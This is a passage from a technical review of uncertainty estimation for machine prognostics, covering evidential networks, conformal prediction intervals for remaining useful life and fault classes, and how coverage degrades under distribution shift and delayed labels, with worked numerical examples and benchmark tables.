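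With the penalty in place, the uncertainty may also persist when it should disappear. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that it can remain even with infinite data. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) find in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* that the score mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. They attribute this to the loss and the lack of out-of-distribution examples in training.

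Defenders reply that the score can be useful without being an exact measurement. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the mathematical criticism but treats the score as a practical heuristic, relying on a penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) goes further, claiming that the standard design has a basis in statistical learning theory. Defenders also have experimental support from Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, where evidential networks were considerably better than the other methods at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. The networks lost this advantage when the researchers measured accuracy on the cases left after rejecting uncertain ones, because their predictions were less accurate to begin with.

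The critics largely accept that the scores can rank inputs. Shen and colleagues say that evidential networks can work well in practice despite poor uncertainty estimates, and they suggest adding a method that represents uncertainty about the model itself, which takes more computation. A plant can therefore use the score to decide which signals engineers should examine first, if it sets the threshold on held-out assets. But a score of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of error, and a score that stays constant as failure records accumulate does not show that the plant has enough data.

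## Prediction intervals with a coverage guarantee

Ensembles, Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks base their intervals on assumptions about noise, kernels or priors. If an assumption is wrong, a "95%" interval may contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. Conformal prediction instead sets the interval's width from the model's errors on data it was not trained on. For any model, however poor, it guarantees average coverage if the data meet one condition.

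### Setting the width from past errors

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, apply it to RUL forecasts and believe they were the first to do so. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled cases at random into training data and a calibration set of $n$ cases, and train the model on the training data only.
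2. Forecast each calibration case and record the absolute error, $S_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$.
3. Sort these errors and take the $k$-th smallest as $q$, where $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage.
4. For each new case, report the interval $\hat{y} \pm q$.

Suppose a plant holds out 19 engines, makes one forecast for each and wants 90% coverage. Then $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so $q$ is the 18th smallest error. If the two largest errors are 14 and 23 cycles, $q$ is 14, and a forecast of 52 cycles becomes an interval from 38 to 66. For 95% coverage, $k = 19$, so $q$ is the largest error and the interval runs from 29 to 75.

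### Why the guarantee holds

The coverage guarantee requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition.

Now suppose a 20th engine arrives. If the engines are exchangeable, its error is equally likely to be the smallest of the 20, the second smallest and so on up to the largest. Whenever it ranks 18th or lower, at least two of the 19 calibration errors are larger, so it cannot exceed the 18th smallest of them. The interval therefore contains the true life with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In general,

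$$P(S_{n+1} \le q) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

if no two errors are equal, and ties can only raise the probability.

The guarantee does not depend on the distribution of the errors or the quality of the model. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration set, so its intervals are wide. An overfitted model also gets wide intervals. Its errors may be close to zero on the engines it was trained on, but the procedure uses its errors on engines it has never seen. This protection disappears if engineers also use the calibration set to choose between models or to decide when to stop training.

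### Too few failures for a finite interval

With 18 calibration errors and a target of 95%, $k$ is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 errors. A new error exceeds all 18 with a probability of 1/19, so even the largest calibration error gives only 94.7% coverage. The only interval with a 95% guarantee is infinitely wide. If a program uses the largest error instead, the interval looks normal but lacks the stated guarantee.

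A finite interval with coverage $1-\alpha$ requires at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ calibration errors, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. A plant with seven recorded failures can guarantee at most 87.5% coverage (7/8), and only if it keeps all seven out of training. At these minimum sizes, the largest error sets the width, so one unusual failure can make every interval too wide to use.

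Full conformal prediction refits the model for each candidate answer, so it does not need to set cases aside. This takes far more computation, but all the failures count towards the minimum.

### How far one calibration set can fall short

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. A plant has only one calibration set, and if its 19 engines happen to be easy to forecast, the intervals will be too narrow for as long as the plant uses them. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits Vovk with showing in 2012 that coverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution. The distribution's parameters are $k$ and $n+1-k$ when the cases are independent.

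With 19 calibration errors and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and about one calibration set in 12 gives coverage below 80%. With 199 errors, the standard deviation falls to about 2 points.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue that the usual guarantee is much less useful in engineering because calibration sets are often small. They propose a guarantee about the coverage of the single predictor an engineer has. For example, suppose a plant uses the largest of its 19 calibration errors as $q$. Coverage falls below 90% only if all 19 errors lie within the smallest 90% of possible errors, which has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or 14%. The plant can therefore be 86% sure of at least 90% coverage, and would need 29 errors to be 95% sure.

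Measuring coverage on test data adds a second source of random variation, as *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out. In *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025), intervals of ±13.5% around the predicted life covered 95.24% of test cases, against a target of 95%. The 95% confidence interval for that coverage ran from 88.25% to 98.69%, so the test could not rule out a miss rate more than twice the intended 5%.

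### Sets of fault classes

For fault diagnosis, the procedure returns a set of labels instead of an interval. A common score is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. If the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 0.80, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 20%. A signal with probabilities of 74%, 16% and 10% gets one label, while a signal with 45%, 40% and 15% gets two. A mechanic can use the number of labels as a simple measure of how ambiguous the signal is.

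The guarantee holds even if the classifier is overconfident, but the prediction sets become larger. Suppose the classifier is wrong on three of the 19 calibration cases and gives the true class a probability below 1% each time. The 18th smallest score then exceeds 0.99, and the set includes every class with a probability of 1% or more.

When faults are rare, average coverage, like accuracy, can be high even if the prediction sets are wrong for every faulty machine. Engineers can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for each class from calibration examples of that class. But with fewer than 19 calibration examples of a fault, the threshold for 95% coverage is infinite, so every set must include that fault. The method also cannot identify faults missing from the training classes, because they never appear in any set.

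*Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) applies prediction sets to the CWRU bearing data, using 1,024-point segments recorded at the drive end of the motor under one load. The dataset has only one healthy bearing in that position, so the healthy calibration and test segments must all come from it. At best, the guarantee therefore covers new segments from that bearing, not from other bearings.

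### Intervals that adapt to the case

Split conformal prediction gives every forecast the same width. That is wasteful for easy cases and dangerous for hard ones. A normalised score divides each error by an estimate of how difficult the case is:

$$S_i = \frac{|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{\sigma(x_i)}$$

The new interval is $\hat{y} \pm q\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is a second model's estimate of the typical error. If $q$ is 1.8 and $\sigma(x)$ is 5 cycles for a worn engine and 20 for a new one, the intervals are ±9 and ±36 cycles. The coverage guarantee still holds on average if these estimates are bad, but the intervals are then too wide for some engines and too narrow for others.

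Javanmardi and Hüllermeier train the difficulty model on the forecasting model's training errors. Overfitting undermines this, because memorised cases have small errors regardless of their difficulty. In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, Boruah (2026) avoids the problem with cross-fitting, dividing the training data into five parts and measuring the errors on each part with a model trained on the other four.

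Conformalised quantile regression starts with a model that forecasts a lower and an upper limit directly. Training uses the pinball loss, which charges different amounts for forecasts that are too high and too low. For a limit that 95% of true values should fall below, a forecast one cycle too low costs 0.95 and a forecast one cycle too high costs 0.05, so training pushes the limit upwards until about 95% of training values lie below it. Such limits may not hold on new data. The calibration score is therefore the distance by which the true value falls outside the limits:

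$$S_i = \max\{\hat{l}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - \hat{u}(x_i)\}$$

Here $\hat{l}$ and $\hat{u}$ are the lower and upper limits. The score is negative when the true value lies between them. If the limits are 30 and 70 cycles and $q$ is 4, the final interval runs from 26 to 74. If $q$ is −3, the original limits were too wide and the interval shrinks to 33 to 67. The limits need not be equally far from the central forecast, which is useful for RUL when a part is more likely to fail well before the forecast than well after it.

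### Average coverage and the hardest cases

Average coverage can hide poor coverage for one machine or one kind of case, as it did for the heavily loaded gearboxes earlier. Boruah's results show how large such differences can be. Her data cover 437 steels, and the model uses composition and processing to predict fatigue strength, the repeated stress a steel can withstand. The model looks excellent by the usual measure, with an $R^2$ of 0.976. She targeted 90% coverage, repeated the experiment on 50 random splits and grouped the test steels into quarters by predicted strength. The table shows her averages.

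| Method | Coverage, all steels | Coverage, strongest quarter | Mean width (MPa) | Mean width, strongest quarter (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 91.8% | 75.8% | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Normalised scores | 90.6% | 87.2% | 95.0 | 169.5 |
| Group-wise calibration | 93.0% | 93.5% | 106.5 | 200.5 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 92.0% | 81.6% | 200.3 | 341.9 |
| Gaussian process, no calibration | 88.7% | 73.9% | 72.8 | 89.1 |

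Split conformal prediction met its coverage target overall, but its intervals missed the true strength of almost one in four of the strongest steels, for which Boruah notes that design margins are tightest. The model's errors for these steels had a standard deviation about 2.7 times that for the other steels, though its predictions were not biased. Normalised scores narrowed the intervals for steels that were easy to predict and widened them for those that were hard, which recovered most of the missing coverage without increasing the average width.

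Conformalised quantile regression did worse here. Before calibration, its limits covered only 76.5% of steels, and the errors in those limits varied with strength range. Calibration applies the same correction to every interval, so the weakest steels also got intervals 200 MPa wide. The method could do better with more data for training the limits.

Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, runs the procedure separately in each group. The guarantee then holds within every group, but each calibration set is smaller. Boruah had 87 calibration steels, or about 22 per quarter, and she attributes the method's extra coverage partly to rounding in such small groups. This effect is modest, since the expected coverage for a group of 22 is 21/23, or 91.3%, by the rank argument. A 95% target would require at least 19 cases per group.

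Engineers must be able to assign a new case to a group before knowing its true value. For RUL, that means grouping engines by forecast remaining life, since their true remaining life is unknown. The guarantee for the group with the shortest forecasts then covers engines forecast to fail soon. An engine that is about to fail but has a forecast of 100 cycles belongs to another group, so that guarantee does not cover it.

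Calibrating for one machine is realistic only when labels keep arriving. A soft sensor checked against one laboratory sample per shift provides 19 errors in about a week, although a week of similar operation may not represent the next month. An engine that has not failed yet has no RUL errors of its own to calibrate on.

Simulators can supply enough data to combine groups with normalised scores. In *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026) applied conformal prediction to networks that estimate how strongly reactor fuel shields its own nuclei from neutrons. With a single threshold for all outputs, coverage was too high where shielding was weak and too low where it was strong. Grouping predictions by shielding strength corrected this. Within those groups, normalising the scores narrowed the 99% intervals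 by an average of 50% to 64%, depending on the network, and the 95% intervals by 19% to 35%. When each of the 2,880 outputs had its own group, normalising narrowed the 99% intervals by only 3% to 13%, because difficulty varied mostly between outputs. Each of those groups had 1,500 calibration errors, far more than a plant could collect from failures.

Grouping cases, however finely, does not guarantee coverage for each individual case. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) cites proofs that when inputs vary continuously, finite intervals cannot provide this guarantee without further assumptions about the data.

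### Repeated measurements from one asset

The rank argument treats each calibration error as a separate case, but plant data usually include hundreds of readings from each engine. A model that overestimates an engine's life today will probably do so tomorrow, so its errors on that engine are more like one another than like its errors on a new engine. The individual rows are therefore not exchangeable.

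As an extreme case, suppose each engine has its own forecast error, which stays the same over time, and the calibration set has four engines with 200 readings each. For 95% coverage, the ordinary rule takes the 761st smallest of the 800 errors, which belongs to the engine with the largest error. A fifth engine has a one-in-five chance of a still larger error, so the supposed 95% interval has 80% coverage. More readings from the same four engines would not raise the coverage.

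Lee and colleagues' hierarchical conformal prediction corrects the sample size by counting engines instead of individual readings. It gives each of the $K$ calibration engines a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among its readings, and assigns the remaining $1/(K+1)$ to an imaginary infinite error. The threshold is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. With four engines, the finite errors have only 80% of the weight, so a 95% interval is infinite. The minimum of 19 cases for 95% coverage therefore becomes 19 engines, regardless of how many readings each one has.

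*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) separates two conditions that the method requires. Engines must be exchangeable with one another, and readings must be exchangeable within each engine. The second condition is hard to meet because wear follows a time order. It can hold for a forecast made at a random moment in an engine's life, but not for forecasts made only in the last 25 cycles.

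Coverage also suffers if calibration readings come from engines already in the training data. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured this on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated run-to-failure data for turbofan engines. They calibrated four conformal methods twice, once on whole engines reserved for calibration and once on rows drawn at random, which split each engine's history between training and calibration. The data splits, random seeds and tuned settings were otherwise identical, and the test engines were new to the model but ran under the same conditions.

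The table shows averages over ten runs with a 95% coverage target. The worst band is the one with the lowest coverage among five bands of remaining life. Width is a share of the full range of remaining life, which Lawal and colleagues capped at 125 cycles. The conformal Gaussian process normalises its scores by the process's own standard deviation, and the weighted method gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs.

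| Method | Coverage: by engine / by row | Worst band: by engine / by row | Width: by engine / by row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% / 90% | 90% / 78% | 0.66 / 0.50 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 95% / 93% | 85% / 81% | 0.54 / 0.48 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% / 91% | 91% / 80% | 0.74 / 0.52 |
| Weighted quantile regression | 95% / 94% | 86% / 81% | 0.54 / 0.49 |

Lawal and colleagues report that row-level calibration lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 points, although the rounded figures for the weighted method differ by only one point. In the worst band, the loss reached 12 points. The intervals were also 10% to 30% narrower, which an engineer could easily mistake for an improvement. This happened because the same memorisation that inflates test scores made the calibration errors too small. The problem would not show up in a test set drawn by row.

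Split conformal prediction lost the most in both columns. Calibrating by engine gave it valid coverage but made its intervals much less precise, at about 80 cycles wide on a scale of 125.

Even then, none of the four methods reached 95% in its worst band. Lawal and colleagues' recommendations place the largest loss near the end of life, where a missed failure matters most. Group-wise calibration by forecast life is a natural remedy to test. Run-to-failure data suit it unusually well because each engine normally passes through every band, so the same 19 engines could calibrate all five bands.

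## What happens to uncertainty estimates when conditions change

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, and a change in the plant can suddenly break that condition. Other methods offer no such guarantee, but their intervals and probabilities also come from data recorded before the change. The type of change determines how far coverage falls and whether engineers can notice in time.

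### Three changes at one power plant

Suppose a model forecasts a gas-fired power plant's electrical output from air temperature, pressure and humidity. In its training and calibration data, 80% of the hours were mild and 20% were hot, and the hottest reached 37 °C. Its 90% intervals contain the true output in 94% of mild hours and 74% of hot ones, or 90% of all hours.

A hot summer then changes the mix to 30% mild hours and 70% hot ones. This is covariate shift with overlapping inputs. The mix of weather changes, but the same weather still produces the same output, and the training data include both kinds of hour. Coverage stays at 94% in mild hours and 74% in hot ones, but average coverage falls to 0.3 × 94% + 0.7 × 74% = 80%.

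In a 43 °C heatwave, the model has to extrapolate beyond its training range. The physics may not have changed, but the training data include no output measurements at 43 °C, and the calibration set includes no hours that hot from which to estimate the model's errors.

Finally, dirt builds up on the compressor blades, and the plant produces less power at 25 °C than it did a year earlier. This is conditional shift, a change in the relation between input and output. The weather readings look normal, but the forecasts are now too high.

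### What the inputs can reveal

Engineers can detect covariate shift and extrapolation without labels. A range check on each sensor catches the 43 °C hour but misses unfamiliar combinations, such as 35 °C with very high humidity when the training data contain each condition only separately. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can detect unfamiliar combinations as well. If its AUROC on held-out inputs stays near 50%, it has detected no difference between the two periods.

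A change in the inputs does not always make predictions worse, and it can have more than one cause. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* that a fault can itself push a machine away from its set speed or load. A gearbox model's inputs therefore change both when the plant raises the load and when a tooth cracks, and an input check alone may not distinguish the two.

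No check on the weather readings can reveal that the compressor is dirty. Engineers need to compare the forecasts with the actual output (the labels) to see that the forecasts have become too high. They could also add a sensor that responds to the cause, such as one that measures the pressure drop across the air filter, if dirt collects there too.

*Time to Retrain?* (2024) presents CDSeer, a detector for conditional shift that needs fewer labels, which helps where labels are expensive. On a company's internal data, it improved precision (the share of alarms that are correct) by 57.1% over the best earlier method while using 99% fewer labels. But even a few labels can be impossible to get if each one requires a machine to fail.

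### A benchmark with three levels of shift

In a preprint, Lawal and colleagues measured how much coverage 12 methods of producing 95% intervals lose as conditions move away from the training data. They tested the methods on seven public engineering datasets, each at three levels of shift.

One dataset records the hourly output of a real power plant. For the test without shift, the researchers took the coolest 75% of hours and split them at random into training and test data. For the soft shift, they made hotter hours less likely to enter the training data. An hour at the average temperature had a 50% chance, and an hour one standard deviation hotter had an 18% chance. The remaining hours became the test data, which were hotter on average but overlapped in temperature with the training data. For the hard shift, they trained on the coolest 75% of hours and tested on the hottest 25%.

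The table lists the hard shift for each dataset.

| Prediction | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Heating load of simulated buildings | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Water resistance of yacht hulls | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Compressor wear in a simulated ship turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
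| Remaining life of simulated turbofan engines | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
| Carbon monoxide from a low-cost street sensor | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

The first five tests require extrapolation. The engine and street-sensor tests involve conditional shifts, because the old and new inputs overlap widely but their relation to the value being predicted changes.

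The next table gives average coverage over the seven datasets for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. The worst group is the part of the test data with the lowest coverage, such as one band of humidity. Interval width is a share of the predicted quantity's full range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
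| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees, normal distribution | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees, quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
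| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |

Without shift, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. Under soft shift, most averages fell slightly, but coverage in the worst group was usually 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. For the concrete, yacht and ship turbine datasets, the researchers grouped cases by the variable that shifted, so the worst group was the one furthest from the training data.

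Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75%. Extrapolation reduced coverage far more than conditional shift did, to an average of 46% compared with 81%. The drop in coverage also varied by dataset. The typical forecast error grew by a factor of 1.4 on the power plant dataset and 70 on the yacht dataset, and coverage generally fell furthest where the error grew most. A few labels from the new conditions can therefore provide a warning, because a clear rise in forecast errors suggests that the intervals have also become unreliable.

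A method could forecast accurately and still give poor intervals. Split conformal prediction had the smallest average forecast error under hard shift, but its intervals covered only 48% of cases because they could not widen as the errors grew. A statistical test found no consistent ranking of the methods, although with seven datasets it could detect only large differences.

The street sensor, the benchmark's only field deployment over time, stood beside a certified analyser on an Italian road, and the models learned to estimate carbon monoxide from its readings. In one run, the prediction intervals of every method examined contained the measured value in at least 93% of held-out hours from before December. In each month from December to March, coverage was between 69% and 74% for the Gaussian process and between 86% and 93% for conformalised quantile regression. For any single input, no more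 than 1.6% of the new readings fell outside the training range, so a range check would have flagged few of them.

### Three ways the intervals failed

Models based on decision trees cannot follow a trend beyond their training range, because every input beyond a tree's last threshold ends up in the same final group. When Lawal and colleagues raised the glazing of the simulated buildings from 25% to 40%, two tree-based methods still predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², although the true average was 25.4. The tree-based methods' prediction intervals contained the true value for between 2% and 4% of these buildings and for none of the fast yachts. Conformal calibration did not help, because it widens the intervals based on errors at familiar glazing levels.

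A Gaussian process widens its intervals away from the training data, but the kernel determines how fast. With the default kernel, the intervals for the ship turbine contained every true value, but they were useless because they were twice as wide as the target's entire range. Selecting the kernel on validation data lowered coverage from 100% to 80%, and the intervals were still 1.4 times the range. For the heating load, the same change raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

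Deep ensembles generally gave wider intervals to forecasts with larger errors, but the intervals were often too narrow. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between interval width and actual error was 0.65, yet coverage was only 60%. Suppose an ensemble gives intervals of ±20 and ±40 megawatts for two hours, and its errors are 30 and 60 megawatts. The worse forecast has the wider interval, but both intervals miss the actual value. Multiplying the widths by 1.5 would correct both, but finding that factor requires labeled data from the new conditions. The researchers did not test whether a factor fitted to the old data would work.

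### Why tuning did not transfer

Lawal and colleagues tuned each method using only the training data, as a plant would have to do before installation. They judged the settings by the Winkler score, where lower is better. For 95% intervals, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the observed value.

Under hard shift, settings that improved the score on validation data did not reliably improve it on test data. Across 280 comparisons, the rank correlation between validation and test improvements was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. The tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of the hard-shift cases. Individual results varied widely. Tuning made the conformal Gaussian process's score 419% worse for the ship turbine and 60% better for the heating load.

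Engineers cannot use validation data to choose between kernels whose predictions differ only outside the range of those data. Two kernels may fit the power plant's output equally well up to 37 °C but give very different prediction intervals at 43 °C. This is a form of underspecification, and more validation data from the same range would not resolve it. Engineers can instead compare several kernels, use known physical trends to rule some out, or collect a few measurements in the new range.

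The benchmark has several limits. The researchers used at most 3,000 training cases per model, and the hard yacht test had only 154. Three of the seven datasets come from simulators and one comes from towing-tank tests. They also chose where each hard shift begins, so the range of 40% to 75% is not a forecast for any particular plant. They did not try recalibrating the non-conformal methods, which might have recovered some coverage for the ensembles. The work has not been peer reviewed, and some of its references still contain notes to check the details.

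### Weighting the calibration errors

When old and new inputs overlap, engineers can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, base the weights on the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which measures how much more common an input has become. For a new input $x$, calibration error $i$ receives the share

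$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

and an imaginary infinite error receives the remaining share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total. The interval's half-width is the smallest error at which the accumulated share reaches the target coverage. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the idea with two groups of cases, and the same calculation applies to the power plant's hot summer. Mild hours fell from 80% to 30% of the total, so each mild hour gets a weight of 30/80 = 0.375. Hot hours rose from 20% to 70%, so each hot hour gets a weight of 70/20 = 3.5. In a calibration set of 80 mild and 20 hot hours, the hot hours then make up 70% of the total weight.

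Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of cases without shift but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Weighting with the exact ratio restored coverage to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between repetitions than it had without shift, because a few heavily weighted errors largely determined the width of the intervals.

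The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w(x_j)\right)^2}{\sum_j w(x_j)^2}$$

For the power plant, the effective sample size is $100^2/(80 \times 0.375^2 + 20 \times 3.5^2) \approx 39$, so the 100 calibration hours provide about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones.

If the weights leave too little information, the method returns an infinite interval, effectively abstaining. For a new hot hour, the infinite error's share of the total weight is 3.5/103.5, or 3.4%, which is below 5%, so a 95% interval is finite. With half as many calibration hours in the same proportions, the share would be 3.5/53.5, or 6.5%, and every hot hour would get an infinite interval.

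Plant operators rarely know the exact ratio, but they can estimate it with a classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new inputs. If the classifier gives an input an 80% probability of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Lawal and colleagues used such a classifier to weight conformalised quantile regression, the twelfth method in their benchmark. The table shows their results.

| Dataset | Effective sample size, soft shift | Abstention, soft shift | Effective sample size, hard shift | Abstention, hard shift | Coverage of finite intervals, hard shift |
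|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Heating load | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% | none |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yachts | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% | none |
| Ship turbine | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% | none |
| Turbofan engines | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Street sensor | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Weighting helped under soft shift. Excluding the turbofan engines, the finite intervals covered 95% of cases on average and 92% in the worst group, compared with 91% and 83% without weights. The method abstained often only where the effective sample size was below about 40. Abstention rose slightly, from 26% to 28%, when the researchers used the exact ratio on the same six datasets, so better estimates of the ratio would not have reduced it.

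Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average and on 98% in the five extrapolation tests. Abstaining is the right response to extrapolation, because the calibration errors contain no information about the new region. The effective sample size did not reliably signal the problem, because its formula includes the calibration weights but not the weight of the new case. For the ship turbine, it was 86 even though every interval was infinite. A plant should therefore monitor the abstention rate as well as the effective sample size.

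The few finite intervals can also miss the true value. For concrete, the method returned about eight finite intervals per run, and only 67% of them contained the true strength. Eight cases are too few to estimate coverage precisely, but they show that a finite interval doesn't prove the input resembles the training data.

Weighting by inputs cannot correct a conditional shift. In the power plant with the dirty compressor, the weather is the same as before, so the weights are close to 1 and the intervals stay centred on forecasts that are too high. The finite intervals had good coverage for the turbofan engines and the street sensor, but coverage was not guaranteed in either case.

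### Adjusting the intervals as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal inference corrects coverage using the labels themselves, so it can respond to conditional shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a level $\alpha_t$ that changes after each label:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

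Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A lower level makes the next interval wider.

Suppose the target miss rate is 0.1, the step size is 0.02 and the level starts at 0.1. After a miss, the level falls to 0.1 + 0.02 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.082, so the next interval is set for 91.8% coverage. After a hit, it rises to 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.102. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level is stable when one interval in ten misses. If a sudden change makes every interval miss, the level drops below zero after six labels and the interval becomes infinite.

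With a larger step, the intervals adjust faster but their widths are less stable. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the same fall below zero would take 23 misses. For a soft sensor with one laboratory sample every eight hours, that is almost eight days instead of two. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later method that adapts to changes in the size of the distribution shift, so engineers do not have to know that size in advance.

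Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock-market volatility. For one company, intervals with a fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to the 90% target. The method also has a guarantee that makes no assumption about the data. After $T$ labels, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

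In the example, the limit is 46/T. After 100 labels, it is 0.46, so the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 56%. After 1,000 labels, it is 0.046, but collecting that many takes 11 months at one sample per shift. Actual coverage is often much better than this worst case.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage over time. Intervals that are infinite 90% of the time and empty 10% of the time would satisfy a 90% guarantee. Coverage can also be poor in the first days after a change if the intervals were too wide during the stable months before it.

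### Late failure labels

The update depends on whether an earlier interval missed the true value, which may not be known for years when forecasting remaining useful life (RUL). The limit of 46/T falls to 0.1 after 460 failures, which would take 23 years at 20 failures a year.

Delayed outcomes weaken the guarantee further. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse forecasts whose outcomes arrive $\tau$ steps later. With a delay of five steps, the sixth level depends on the outcome of the first forecast, the seventh on the second, and so on. The process therefore splits into five sequences, each with a fifth of the labels. In the example, the limit becomes 46τ/T, so with this delay the plant needs five times as many labels for the same guarantee. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), the constants in the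 guarantees are similarly multiplied by $D$ when labels arrive up to $D$ rounds late.

How much a delay matters depends on how long past errors remain informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which the errors lose their correlation. Suppose a soft sensor's errors have a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next. After ten steps the correlation is still 0.60, so a late label helps estimate the current error. After 40 steps it is 0.13, and an adjustment based on that label mostly responds to conditions that have passed. El Halabi and Brandt tested the ratio only on simulated errors. It explained the quality of the intervals well for errors of this kind, but less well when the size of the errors varied over time or the process switched between regimes. The ratio still needs testing on plant data.

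The time a failure label takes to arrive also depends on the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which concerns language models that retrieve documents, proves that late labels leave one of its guarantees intact if the delay is unrelated to the outcomes. RUL forecasts violate that condition. Suppose a plant forecasts 50 weeks for each of 100 gearboxes, with an interval from 35 to 65 weeks. Every label that arrives in the first 34 weeks is a miss, because it comes from a gearbox that failed before its interval began. This happens even if the intervals are perfectly calibrated, so the adaptive method would widen them unnecessarily.

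Preventive maintenance can cause the opposite error. If mechanics replace the most worn gearboxes before they fail, the plant never records the early failures that would have counted as misses. The recorded miss rate is then too low, and the method makes the intervals too narrow.

### Updating a fault classifier without labels

When true labels arrive too late, a plant can let a fault classifier train on its own labels for new signals. Liu and colleagues use this approach for gearboxes and motors under unknown operating conditions. They keep a frozen copy of the original network, which labels each incoming signal, and train a second copy on the labels that pass two checks. First, the frozen network must have high confidence in the label. Second, a value it computes from the signal, originally trained to estimate the operating condition, must stay close to its recent average. The second check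 relies on machines usually staying healthy for a long time and then remaining in one faulty state until someone repairs them.

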